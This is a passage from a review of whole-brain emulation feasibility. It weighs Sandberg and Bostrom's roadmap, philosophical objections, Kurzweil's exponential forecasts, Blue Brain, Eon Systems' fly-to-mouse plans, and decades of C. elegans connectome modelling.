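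- What program does the mind run?
- In what instruction set is the program written?
- Which structure in the brain is the basic unit of hardware?
- Which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant?

If the emulator analogy holds, researchers don't need to explain the program, because the scan would copy it. They still have to answer the other three questions, which amount to choosing a level of detail and finding the local rules. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the problem is solved by simulating a given number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. Being able to measure progress toward a goal also doesn't mean the goal is near. Sandberg and Bostrom thought AI lacked such a metric, yet it has advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2008.

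### The assumptions and how to test them

Sandberg and Bostrom state their assumptions explicitly. Some of the tests in this table are theirs, and the rest follow from the assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything about the mind depends on the physical world | No direct test |
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour | Look for errors that persist in a model built from accurate data |
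| Non-organicism | Builders must understand the parts and their interactions, but not the whole | Build a working emulation of a small nervous system from its parts |
| Scale separation | Some level of detail coarser than atoms is sufficient | Emulate one circuit at several levels and compare each version with the original |
| Component tractability | Researchers can model the parts at that level accurately | Predict how cells and synapses respond to new inputs |
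| Simulation tractability | A practical computer can run the model | Measure the memory and computing power that models need |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | Add and remove parts of the body model and compare the behaviour |

Physicalism is the least important assumption here. Sandberg and Bostrom call it convenient but unnecessary, and a species-generic emulation only has to behave and learn correctly. To claim that an emulation would be conscious, they also need to assume multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical materials can produce the same mental state.

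The claim that the brain is computable can be tested but is hard to refute. If a brain model keeps going wrong, the most likely explanation is missing data or a bad neuron model, and researchers would have to rule these out before concluding that something in the brain is uncomputable.

The case depends most on scale separation. Physicists can predict how the different modes of light in a laser grow and decay without following each atom, and Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for something similar in brains. A model might use a simple description of a synapse's effect on signals instead of its detailed chemistry, or track the concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. But experiments may not find a sharp cut-off. Linssen and Koene discuss neuron models divided into many compartments, which modellers can merge to save computing power. Errors increase gradually as compartments are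 merged, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. Without a sharp cut-off, researchers would have to decide how much error to accept, and small errors in different parts of the model could interact.

In their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom treated these matters as unsettled. They adopted Nick Szabo's idea of "falsifiable design", which requires anyone who proposes an untested technology to identify its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. One of the main uncertainties is how much of a neuron's function researchers can deduce from a scan. To find out, researchers could scan a piece of nervous system whose function they already know and see whether any method of interpreting the images recovers that function. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the retina was especially promising because it is accessible, well studied and not excessively complex.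 Later, researchers could train an invertebrate, scan its brain and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that the shortcut is as short as it looks. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, grants physicalism for the sake of argument. He also sets aside the objection that minds need bodies, since anyone able to copy a whole brain should find it comparatively easy to add a body and surroundings. His question is whether copying a person's connectome would reproduce their psychology. The argument goes roughly as follows:

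1. A connectome is a wiring diagram. It leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, and hormones such as testosterone.
2. These chemicals affect psychology. A drug can make someone sleepy, excited or tranquil, probably without changing the connectome at all.
3. So the wiring alone does not determine a person's mental life. Either the organisation that matters lies below the level of the neuron, which Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism, or part of the mind depends on the biological material itself.
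4. If the organisation lies below the neuron, builders must scan and model much more. If they had to copy every molecule, emulation would be infeasible even in the medium to long term.
5. If the material itself matters, no computer model would reproduce the whole mind, however detailed it was.

The first three steps refute the idea that a connectome is enough, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not hold. Levels 4 to 6, which most participants at their workshop chose, all include more than wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom call modelling all the neuromodulatory interactions "probably crucial". Mandelbaum interprets their "clear metric" as the distance to a complete wiring diagram, which is much narrower than what they proposed to measure.

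The fourth step is more damaging, although it doesn't separate the need for more data from the need for more theory. Mandelbaum writes that the lower the relevant level, the more researchers will need to know. They would certainly need more data, but not necessarily more theory, since physicists understand the mechanics of molecules better than anyone understands the computations of a brain region. The problem is at the intermediate levels, which look most likely to be necessary. In 2008, scientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that modeling their interactions quantitatively would be a sizeable challenge. That work requires new knowledge about the brain's components, even if it doesn't require a theory of how the whole brain works.

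The fifth step depends on what makes a state conscious. According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when its owner has a thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it becomes conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so suitable software could have it. The biological theory, which Ned Block defends, instead ties consciousness to the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery.

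One of Block's arguments uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters and could report only three or four of the twelve. But when a cue pointed to one row after the letters had disappeared, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could access only a few, a phenomenon called overflow. This would count against theories on which a state is conscious only if it is available for report. Other researchers interpret the experiment differently, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a live possibility.

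Mandelbaum then extends the argument to motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires. On many theories, a creature without desires cannot have beliefs either. Such uploads would do nothing of their own accord, and he compares them to giant calculators that nobody knows how to control.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, accepts much of this but does not consider it new. He agrees that nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, and that every additional detail means more work and a later arrival. He writes that in more than three decades of discussions, everyone had accepted the point about delay, and most people had expected the wiring alone to be insufficient.

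He rejects the claim about motivation. He argues that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain. Connected to artificial eyes and hands, it would seem to act just as the person would, so an employer could train it, give it incentives and supervise it in the usual way. Employers already manage staff without knowing whether those staff have real motivations.

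A former PhD student of Mandelbaum's replied under Hanson's post that Hanson was attacking a straw man. In the student's reconstruction of the argument, overflow shows that feelings depend on more than the connectome. Motivation depends on feelings, so a copy of the connectome alone would lack people's ordinary drives to act. It would therefore behave differently from the original, and Hanson's appeal to identical behaviour would not address the argument. The student still thought the argument probably fails.

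The paper partly supports both readings. Mandelbaum imagines an energetic person whose connectome produces a "sickly sloth", a difference anyone would notice. But he also considers the case where the biological theory holds only for consciousness and the connectome captures the rest of cognition. The copy should then act like the original, as Hanson assumes.

Feasibility depends little on which reading is correct. If a copy behaves like a sloth when the original did not, the emulation has failed, but this would show only that the wiring is not enough, which Hanson already accepts. A copy that behaves correctly but feels nothing would still count as a success in the sense used here, though it would be no use to anyone hoping to survive as an upload. Hanson's definition also does not establish that anyone can build a device that satisfies it.

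### Where this view and the chain view part

Both sides accept that emulation requires many steps. Sandberg and Bostrom list twenty capabilities it needs, from preserving the tissue to simulating an environment. They and the people who expect a long chain of hurdles disagree about whether any step requires new understanding.

The 2008 roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods, find out whether a suitable level of detail exists, and learn how to deduce function from scans. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model, and its main task is to scale up techniques that already work on a small scale. So the claim that known methods only need scaling up applies to the second phase, and the field is still in the first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved challenge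 and call the choice of essential details "a strictly empirical question".

Researchers might answer this empirical question without a new theory, by running many fairly routine experiments. That would fit Sandberg and Bostrom's view. Koene's complaint that the roadmap neglected system identification also concerns the parts and their local rules. Of the two critics, only Hayworth expects a theory of the whole.

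Schons holds both views, but about different stages. He expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and thinks researchers could then scale the same technologies to mice and humans with an enormous investment. Slicing, imaging and tracing work well across species, so their remaining problems are mainly scale, cost and labour. But recording neural activity often requires a separate breakthrough in method for each species, because some animals lack the genetic tools that would make their neurons glow, and some neurons lie too deep for a microscope to reach.

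A lack of computing power cannot explain why there is still no good model of the worm. According to Schons, one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has. He blames a shortage of the data needed to set the neurons' parameters. If better recordings of the worm are enough to produce a faithful model, that will be strong evidence for the scaling view. But researchers will have to look for something they have not understood about the parts if the models still fail with those recordings.

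## The case for a sudden arrival

People who hold the chain view or the scaling view expect years of work that outsiders could watch. Others expect emulation to arrive suddenly, for one of two reasons that are often confused. Some think a single discovery will make emulation possible. Others think that scanning and computing improve exponentially, so the last stretch will be very fast even if nobody discovers anything fundamental.

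Forecasters who expect brain emulation to come from improving tools can extrapolate from past progress, and later data can prove them wrong. A discovery would depart from that trend, so nobody can date it in advance, and its absence so far is only weak evidence that it will never come.

### A discovery that unlocks the brain

The best argument for a single breakthrough is that the brain appears to repeat its circuits. In 1957 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle reported that neurons stacked in a vertical column of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch. He later proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. About four fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the wiring is even more regular. If a few circuits make up most of the brain, researchers who understood them would have most of what they need to emulate it.

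Biology has a precedent for a single breakthrough. Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and by 1966 biologists had worked out the genetic code, the table that matches DNA sequences to the building blocks of proteins. With small exceptions, the same table works in every living thing. The equivalent for emulation would be a set of rules for inferring each neuron's behaviour from a scan.

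But sixty years after biologists completed the genetic code, nobody can work out an animal's anatomy from its DNA alone, because the code doesn't cover how proteins interact. Researchers who had rules for neurons would similarly still have to scan a brain and test the assembled model. The rules may also be long, with separate entries for hundreds of cell types and chemicals.

### Kurzweil's exponential argument

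The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument based on improving tools in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The Singularity is his name for a period, which he dates to 2045, when technology changes fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. According to *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, he thinks people don't expect it because they don't realise technological progress is largely exponential. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

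For the brain, the argument has three parts:

- **Computing.** Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the brain's functions would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and a detailed upload about 10¹⁹. He expected $1,000 to buy the smaller figure by around 2020.
- **Scanning.** He held that data about the brain were roughly doubling every year. By the late 2020s, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the brain from inside.
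- **Modelling.** Researchers would turn the data into working models one region at a time, as some had already begun to do for hearing.

He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person.

Kurzweil expected a fast finish because of the arithmetic of doubling. If the completed share of a project doubles every T years and now stands at p, the project needs another T × log₂(1/p) years. A project that is 1% complete needs about 6.6 more doublings, which take just under seven years if the share doubles annually. Kurzweil's favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which by his account had sequenced about 1% of the genome halfway through its planned fifteen years. Critics thought it was failing, but it finished on time.

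His 2024 restatement, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045 for the Singularity and 2029 for human-level AI. It forecasts that tiny robots will copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s, a few years later than the first book predicted.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in a 2011 essay. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

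Their main reason for doubting the first is what they call the complexity brake. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. In Kurzweil's own terms, suppose research capacity doubles every a years and the known amount left to explain doubles every b years. The researchers catch up only if a is smaller than b, and a graph of capacity alone cannot show whether it is.

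Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Likewise, duplicating a brain from a scan requires models of what the neurons do. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that this knowledge was growing exponentially. They thought important ideas in science arrive irregularly, which counts against Kurzweil's smooth curves but leaves room for an unexpected discovery.

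Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book. His most interesting reply concerns the genome, which has about three billion base pairs, or some 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. He concluded that the brain's basic design cannot contain more than about 25 million bytes, which is less than many computer programs, and that most of its apparent complexity must come from repeating a few patterns.

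This is a reasonable argument that the brain has a limited number of design principles, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard a brain is to copy. The 25 million bytes are instructions for growing a brain, and they work only inside an embryo, which nobody can simulate in full. Recording just which neuron each human synapse contacts takes about 36 bits per synapse, or about 450 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses, which is about 18 million times the size of those instructions. Kurzweil accepts that experience adds a great deal of information. So the reply supports the hope for a discovery better than the forecast about scanning.

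Cannon (2011) also replied to Allen, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, with the scaling view's argument that copying doesn't require understanding. Kurzweil did not want to rely on that argument, and wrote that he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. In his proposal, researchers would learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, then use those principles in AI. His position is therefore closer to Hayworth's than to Sandberg and Bostrom's, and the complexity brake threatens it more directly.

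His best answer to the brake, in the 2005 book, is that models often get simpler at higher levels. A full model of one insulin-producing cell would be more complicated than a good model of how the pancreas regulates insulin. This is scale separation again, and if it holds for the brain, new molecular detail need not add to the work. Allen and Greaves assumed it would, and neither side could prove its case.

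### Which premises have held up

Computing has come closest to the forecast. A Japanese supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, but a graphics card costing under $1,000 in 2020 performed only about 3 × 10¹³, some 300 times fewer than Kurzweil expected for the price. Schons estimates that a digital neuron with its synapses needs one to ten million operations per second, or between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which the largest machines can perform. But slow connections between processors were also a constraint, making Fudan University's human-sized model run 120 times slower than real time.

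Scanning has improved exponentially too, but far more slowly than Kurzweil assumed. The Allen Institute says that researchers can now record about 100 times more neurons at once than they could 25 years ago, which is a doubling roughly every four years. Annual doubling would have multiplied the number by more than 30 million. The cost of reconstructing a neuron halved about every five years between the original worm connectome and the recent zebrafish work, although the two animals are not strictly comparable.

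The date depends heavily on the doubling time. With doubling every four years, a project at 1% needs about 26 more years, instead of seven with yearly doubling, and even that assumes the trend can continue to the end. The largest recordings in mice cover about 2% of the neurons, often by sacrificing speed or duration. A simple extrapolation from there reaches the whole brain in a little over twenty years, but Schons thinks it may not happen until late this century, if at all. Nobody has built the robots that would work in the capillaries.

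The brake has a mixed record as well. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and are still finding kinds of signalling that it leaves out, as Allen and Greaves would have predicted. In the fly, however, a very simple neuron model has done better than their argument suggested. They were most clearly wrong about building something from scratch, which they thought no easier than the other two routes. Schons writes that large language models already surpass people in many cognitive tasks, and their developers built them without a theory of the brain or a copy of one. The argument that such systems could speed up brain research is separate from Kurzweil's, which rests on his curves for scanners and chips.

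### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, came closer than anyone to testing the hope that brain emulation could succeed quickly. His Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. It started with a small column of rat cortex, on the theory that a good model of one column could be a template for the rest, and it depended on computers becoming fast enough to run larger versions.

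Markram's team recorded from samples of rat neurons, traced their shapes and sorted them into types. Algorithms then filled a virtual block of tissue with cells of each type and placed synapses using rules about how often nearby axons and dendrites connect. The method appeared to make a full connectome unnecessary, because the team could infer most of the wiring from a sample instead of scanning a whole brain.

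In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said that he could build a human brain within ten years and that, if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED. Noah Hutton, who wrote the Scientific American essay *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, heard the promise as a recent graduate and filmed the project for a decade. Markram told him that the finished simulation would speak and be conscious. About three years in, Hutton saw spectacular animations of a small piece of simulated rat brain but little progress toward a human one.

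By then Markram was seeking a larger project. The European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over a decade from 2013. In 2014, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's central vision and Markram's leadership. Mediators largely agreed with the critics, Markram lost control, and the project turned toward building shared tools for brain research.

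Both projects produced real results. In 2015, Blue Brain published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain. The Human Brain Project closed in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not come close to emulating a human brain, but it produced a data and computing platform called EBRAINS, a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers designed to run spiking networks, and personalised models meant to help surgeons treat epilepsy.

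Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, criticized the simulation by asking Hutton how anyone would know whether its activity was right or wrong if it had looked different. A junior Blue Brain scientist similarly admitted that nobody could ever know which kind of variability was right. Hutton sees this as a sign of a deeper mismatch between noisy living tissue and exact computer code, and worries that such models will show what their makers want to see.

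The mismatch itself is not a serious obstacle, since programmers can add noise to a model and real animals vary too. Seung's question is harder to answer. Markram's team could check individual cells and some statistics of the network against experiments, and defenders can fairly point out that the 2015 model reproduced several findings that nobody had fitted it to. But a patch of cortex cut off from the senses and the body produces no behavior that an observer could compare with a rat's. The team also had no complete wiring diagram of the same tissue to check the inferred connections against.

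Schons defends the projects more generally. He says they advanced useful tools and data, although several of the original goals proved harder than expected. He also stresses how early they were. In 2005, nobody had yet built a computational model of even a worm.

The failure counts most strongly against Markram's method, which tried to do without measurements that nobody could yet make on a large scale. It also shows that money, central management and a supercomputer cannot replace those measurements. It does not rule out a sudden discovery, since Blue Brain never had a reliable rule for getting from structure to function. It weakens Kurzweil's argument a little more. Computing power grew enormously between 2009 and 2019, yet the promised brain did not appear, so computing was not what held it back. Kurzweil could still say that scanning was late, but then the timing depends on progress in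 scanning, which is slower than progress in computing.

Newer projects start with measurement. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Questions remain about whether the plan is feasible and useful. A model that only learned to match those data would be a simulation in the sense used here, even if it predicted them well.

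### Eon's two-year mouse

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of its virtual fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028. Its long-term goal is to simulate a human brain.

Eon's main reason is that its fly emulation needed so little detail. The company's chief executive lists four ingredients in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026): the connections between neurons, their strengths as estimated from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple integrate-and-fire rule. Andregg reports 91% "behavior accuracy" and concludes that the wiring holds much of the information. If that is also true of mice, most of the remaining work is mapping their wiring.

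The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian analysis, traces the 91% to an earlier study's predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, so the figure does not measure a fly's behaviour in general. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) said the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. A broader range of behaviour, according to the same post, would probably require learning, better motor interfaces and more functional data.

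Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, argues that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind" (quoted in Clark 2026, *The First whole-brain emulation*). But the neuron count understates the difference in scale. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. The mouse is also a different kind of problem because researchers have to work from incomplete recordings.

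Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, a preview version of the company's homepage, claims that Eon's AI predicts neural firing from anatomy with 70% accuracy. It calls the remaining work "a data problem, not a science problem". A reliable way to predict firing from anatomy would be the discovery that optimists hope for, but the page doesn't explain what the 70% measures or which animals Eon tested the AI on.

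According to the same page, Eon had scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and was scanning about one more each month. A whole mouse brain is around 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning one at this rate would take some forty years. To finish in two years, Eon would have to average about twenty times the rate, with no time left for tracing or modelling. A large increase is believable, since Eon says the rate keeps accelerating and claims to have built a microscope at a hundredth of the usual cost. The page's plan for the first human uploads in "year 2", at four months per person, is harder to believe, because a human brain is more than 2,000 times the size of a mouse's.

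Eon expects the cost of an upload to fall from $7 million to $100,000 over four years, much as the cost of reading genomes fell. The comparison, which Kurzweil also used, fits scanning fairly well because faster machines and automation can help with both, but it fits modelling poorly. Sequencing had a known target, a long string written in four letters, and biologists did not learn what most of it does by reading it cheaply.

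Outside estimates make the timetable look tight even for the map. Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, compares Eon's two years with the nine years Princeton researchers and others spent on part of the mouse's visual system. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading a further $7–21 billion, according to Schons. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports a far lower figure from the research organisation E11 Bio, $100 million over five years, but the five years begin only once its new tools are complete. Eon's seed round, which closed in December 2025, raised $3.5 million.

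Wright also reports an objection from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who thinks the human connectome is too complex ever to simulate fully because experience constantly reshapes it. This reshaping means that an emulation needs rules for learning, which Eon's fly lacks, but it doesn't make emulation impossible. A scan has to capture the connections at one moment, and the learning rules can change them from there.

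Eon is still gathering data for an attempt. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* quotes Wissner-Gross as saying that the team is collecting both wiring data and recordings of activity. By mid-October 2026, the company had published technical notes and videos but no peer-reviewed paper on its embodied fly, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука, and it still named the mouse as its next goal. It had announced no mouse emulation by early December. Eon has said it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. Until it commits to one, it could run a mouse-sized network by 2028 and declare success without showing that the network behaves or learns like a mouse.

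## The worm: a complete wiring diagram without a working model

Eon's plan for the mouse assumes that a brain's wiring contains most of the information an emulation needs. Researchers have had longer to test this idea on the roundworm *C. elegans* than on any other animal. The usual laboratory form is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, each of which biologists can identify in every individual. John White and his colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a network of that size. Yet nobody has built a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes tracking smells, learning to avoid harmful chemicals, and sleeping.

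### What the diagram leaves out

White's group worked on the map for 15 years. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron microscope images. The map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male. It also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, as Varshney and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Later teams corrected the map and reconstructed about ten more worms. They found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

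Even a perfect map of the synapses often would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate. In the living worm, AFD excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers. The strength of a connection is also uncertain, and modellers usually estimate it from the number or size of the synapses.

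The map also doesn't show how a neuron responds to its inputs. Worm neurons behave in many different ways. Biologists lack electrical measurements for most of them, so most models give every neuron the same parameters, according to *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* (2022).

Some signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons don't touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

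Mandelbaum's objection to uploading relied on neuromodulators, and the worm is a concrete case. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, recorded ten neurons as worms steered toward or away from smells. A worm reverses, turns, and then moves forward again. During the reversal, a neuron called RIM releases the neuromodulator tyramine, which lets other neurons change their activity for the turn. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the behaviour and the sequence of neural activity. A model with fixed connections and no substitute for tyramine would probably fail at this ordinary task. But a model might not need to simulate the chemistry, because a programmer could perhaps represent tyramine as a switch that changes how certain neurons respond.

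### An unusual nervous system

Most neurons in a mammal's brain send spikes, but most worm neurons seem to send graded signals, voltages that rise and fall smoothly. A few worm neurons fire all-or-none pulses, which depend on calcium. The integrate-and-fire rule in Eon's fly would therefore misrepresent most of the worm's nervous system. Some worm neurons can also handle separate signals in different parts of the cell, which a model that treats each neuron as a single point cannot reproduce.

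In other respects the worm is much easier. Graded signals are slower than spikes, so a slower microscope can follow them. The worm also has far fewer connections. Its whole nervous system has about as many as a single neuron in a mouse's cortex, which receives input from thousands of others.

These differences limit what we can infer about mammals from the worm. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well over the tiny distances inside a worm. Randi and colleagues note that mammals have neuropeptides too, but that a larger brain might limit how fast and far they act. Fast signalling outside the synapses could therefore be essential in a worm but much less important in a mouse.

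### Thirty years of models

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a physical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Teams in Oregon and Japan planned more ambitious models later in the decade, but neither team carried out its plan, according to a 2025 history in the magazine Asterisk. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react like a real one.

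This method can reproduce the worm's behaviour even when the fitted values are wrong. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) points out that many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. A correct response to a poke is therefore little evidence that the fitted values match the real worm's, so this report classes the Hiroshima worm as a simulation.

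OpenWorm, the best-known project, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, took up the idea, and by early 2011 they had a team. The 2014 paper *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues) described an engine made of separate modules, so that contributors could replace parts as new data arrived. *OpenWorm: overview and recent advances* (Sarma and colleagues, 2018) described one component, c302, that models the neurons and another, Sibernetic, that models a soft body moving through fluid or gel.

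Most of the data the modules needed did not exist. Electrical recordings covered only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from related channels in other species. Signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm could not sense the results of its movements. It crawls but does not follow chemicals or learn.

David Dalrymple's project at MIT, Nemaload, was meant to collect the missing data by using optogenetics to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and recording what happened. He gave a 76% probability that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by mid-2014, and 99.8% by 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. A 2021 review on the forum LessWrong found no significant progress in the previous ten years.

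The forecasts were badly wrong, but they are weak evidence that the science was harder than Dalrymple thought, because nobody carried out the experiments he had in mind. They are stronger evidence that the forecasting was overconfident, since a probability of 99.8% leaves one chance in 500 for everything that could go wrong, including the project losing its leader or its funding.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

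In Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, Randi and colleagues eventually made the kind of measurements Nemaload had planned. They engineered worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein that activates them, an indicator that glows when they are active, and coloured markers that identify them. They held each worm still under a microscope and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, with a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while recording the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The results for many other pairs were inconclusive.

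The team then tested whether the wiring diagram could have predicted these responses. They built a model with connection strengths from the anatomy, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. Neurons with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more. Across all the pairs, however, the predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair (R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero). When the team adjusted the strengths and signs to match the measurements, without adding connections, the fit improved but remained poor.

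To see whether signals outside the wiring were responsible, they repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the vesicles from which neurons release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. Signaling in the mutants matched the anatomy somewhat better than it did in normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, the normal worms showed a connection and the mutants showed none, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the synapses. Some of the signals took less than a second, so neuropeptides can do more than slowly adjust neural activity.

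The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their brains may not work quite normally. Some of the disagreement could also come from the model's assumptions about timing and the shape of each neuron's response.

That second possibility turned out to matter a great deal. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a different model to recordings with optogenetic stimulation. Leaving out some details, its form is

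x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the activity of all the neurons, u(t) is the stimulation, and B describes how the stimulation affects the neurons. Aᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i, and must be zero unless the connectome has a synapse from j to i. Two neurons without a synapse between them can still influence each other through a third. Over two time steps, the effect of j on i is the sum of AᵢₖAₖⱼ over every intermediate neuron k.

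Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they had not used for fitting. It predicted the worms' responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses predicted each other. Models with an equally sparse but shuffled wiring diagram did much worse, and adding connections beyond the real diagram did not help.

So the connectome contains a lot of information about how the worm's brain works. But the researchers needed recordings from living worms to find the strengths and signs of the connections, and anatomy alone had given poor estimates. A scan of a dead worm would be enough only if someone could work out the strengths and signs from it.

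The two studies still conflict on signals outside the synapses. If signals between unconnected neurons travel only through other neurons, they should survive in the *unc-31* mutants, but in 53 pairs they disappeared. Such pairs may be too few to affect the overall score, or the fitted strengths may absorb some of the neuropeptides' effects. Fitting the model to normal worms and testing it on the mutants would help show which.

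A high score on still worms also doesn't establish how well the model would do on moving ones. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded brain activity in freely moving worms and found neurons whose relationship to behaviour changes with the animal's internal state. Worms can also learn within a minute-long trial, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025), so connections that are averaged over many trials, or fixed like the matrix A in the 2024 model, can miss the changes behind a particular action.

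### Models that move

BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, is the most detailed recent attempt to connect a worm's brain to a body. It simulates 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total. Each is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body and receive sensory feedback from it, and the virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical. But the team could check its neuron models against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and it chose the synaptic properties by optimisation.

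Other groups have aimed at a smaller part of the problem. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control crawling, with input from over 100 others. Fitted to whole-brain recordings, the model reproduces the seemingly random switches between forward and backward movement. It can also help researchers work out what gap junctions contribute, one of the details an emulation may or may not need.

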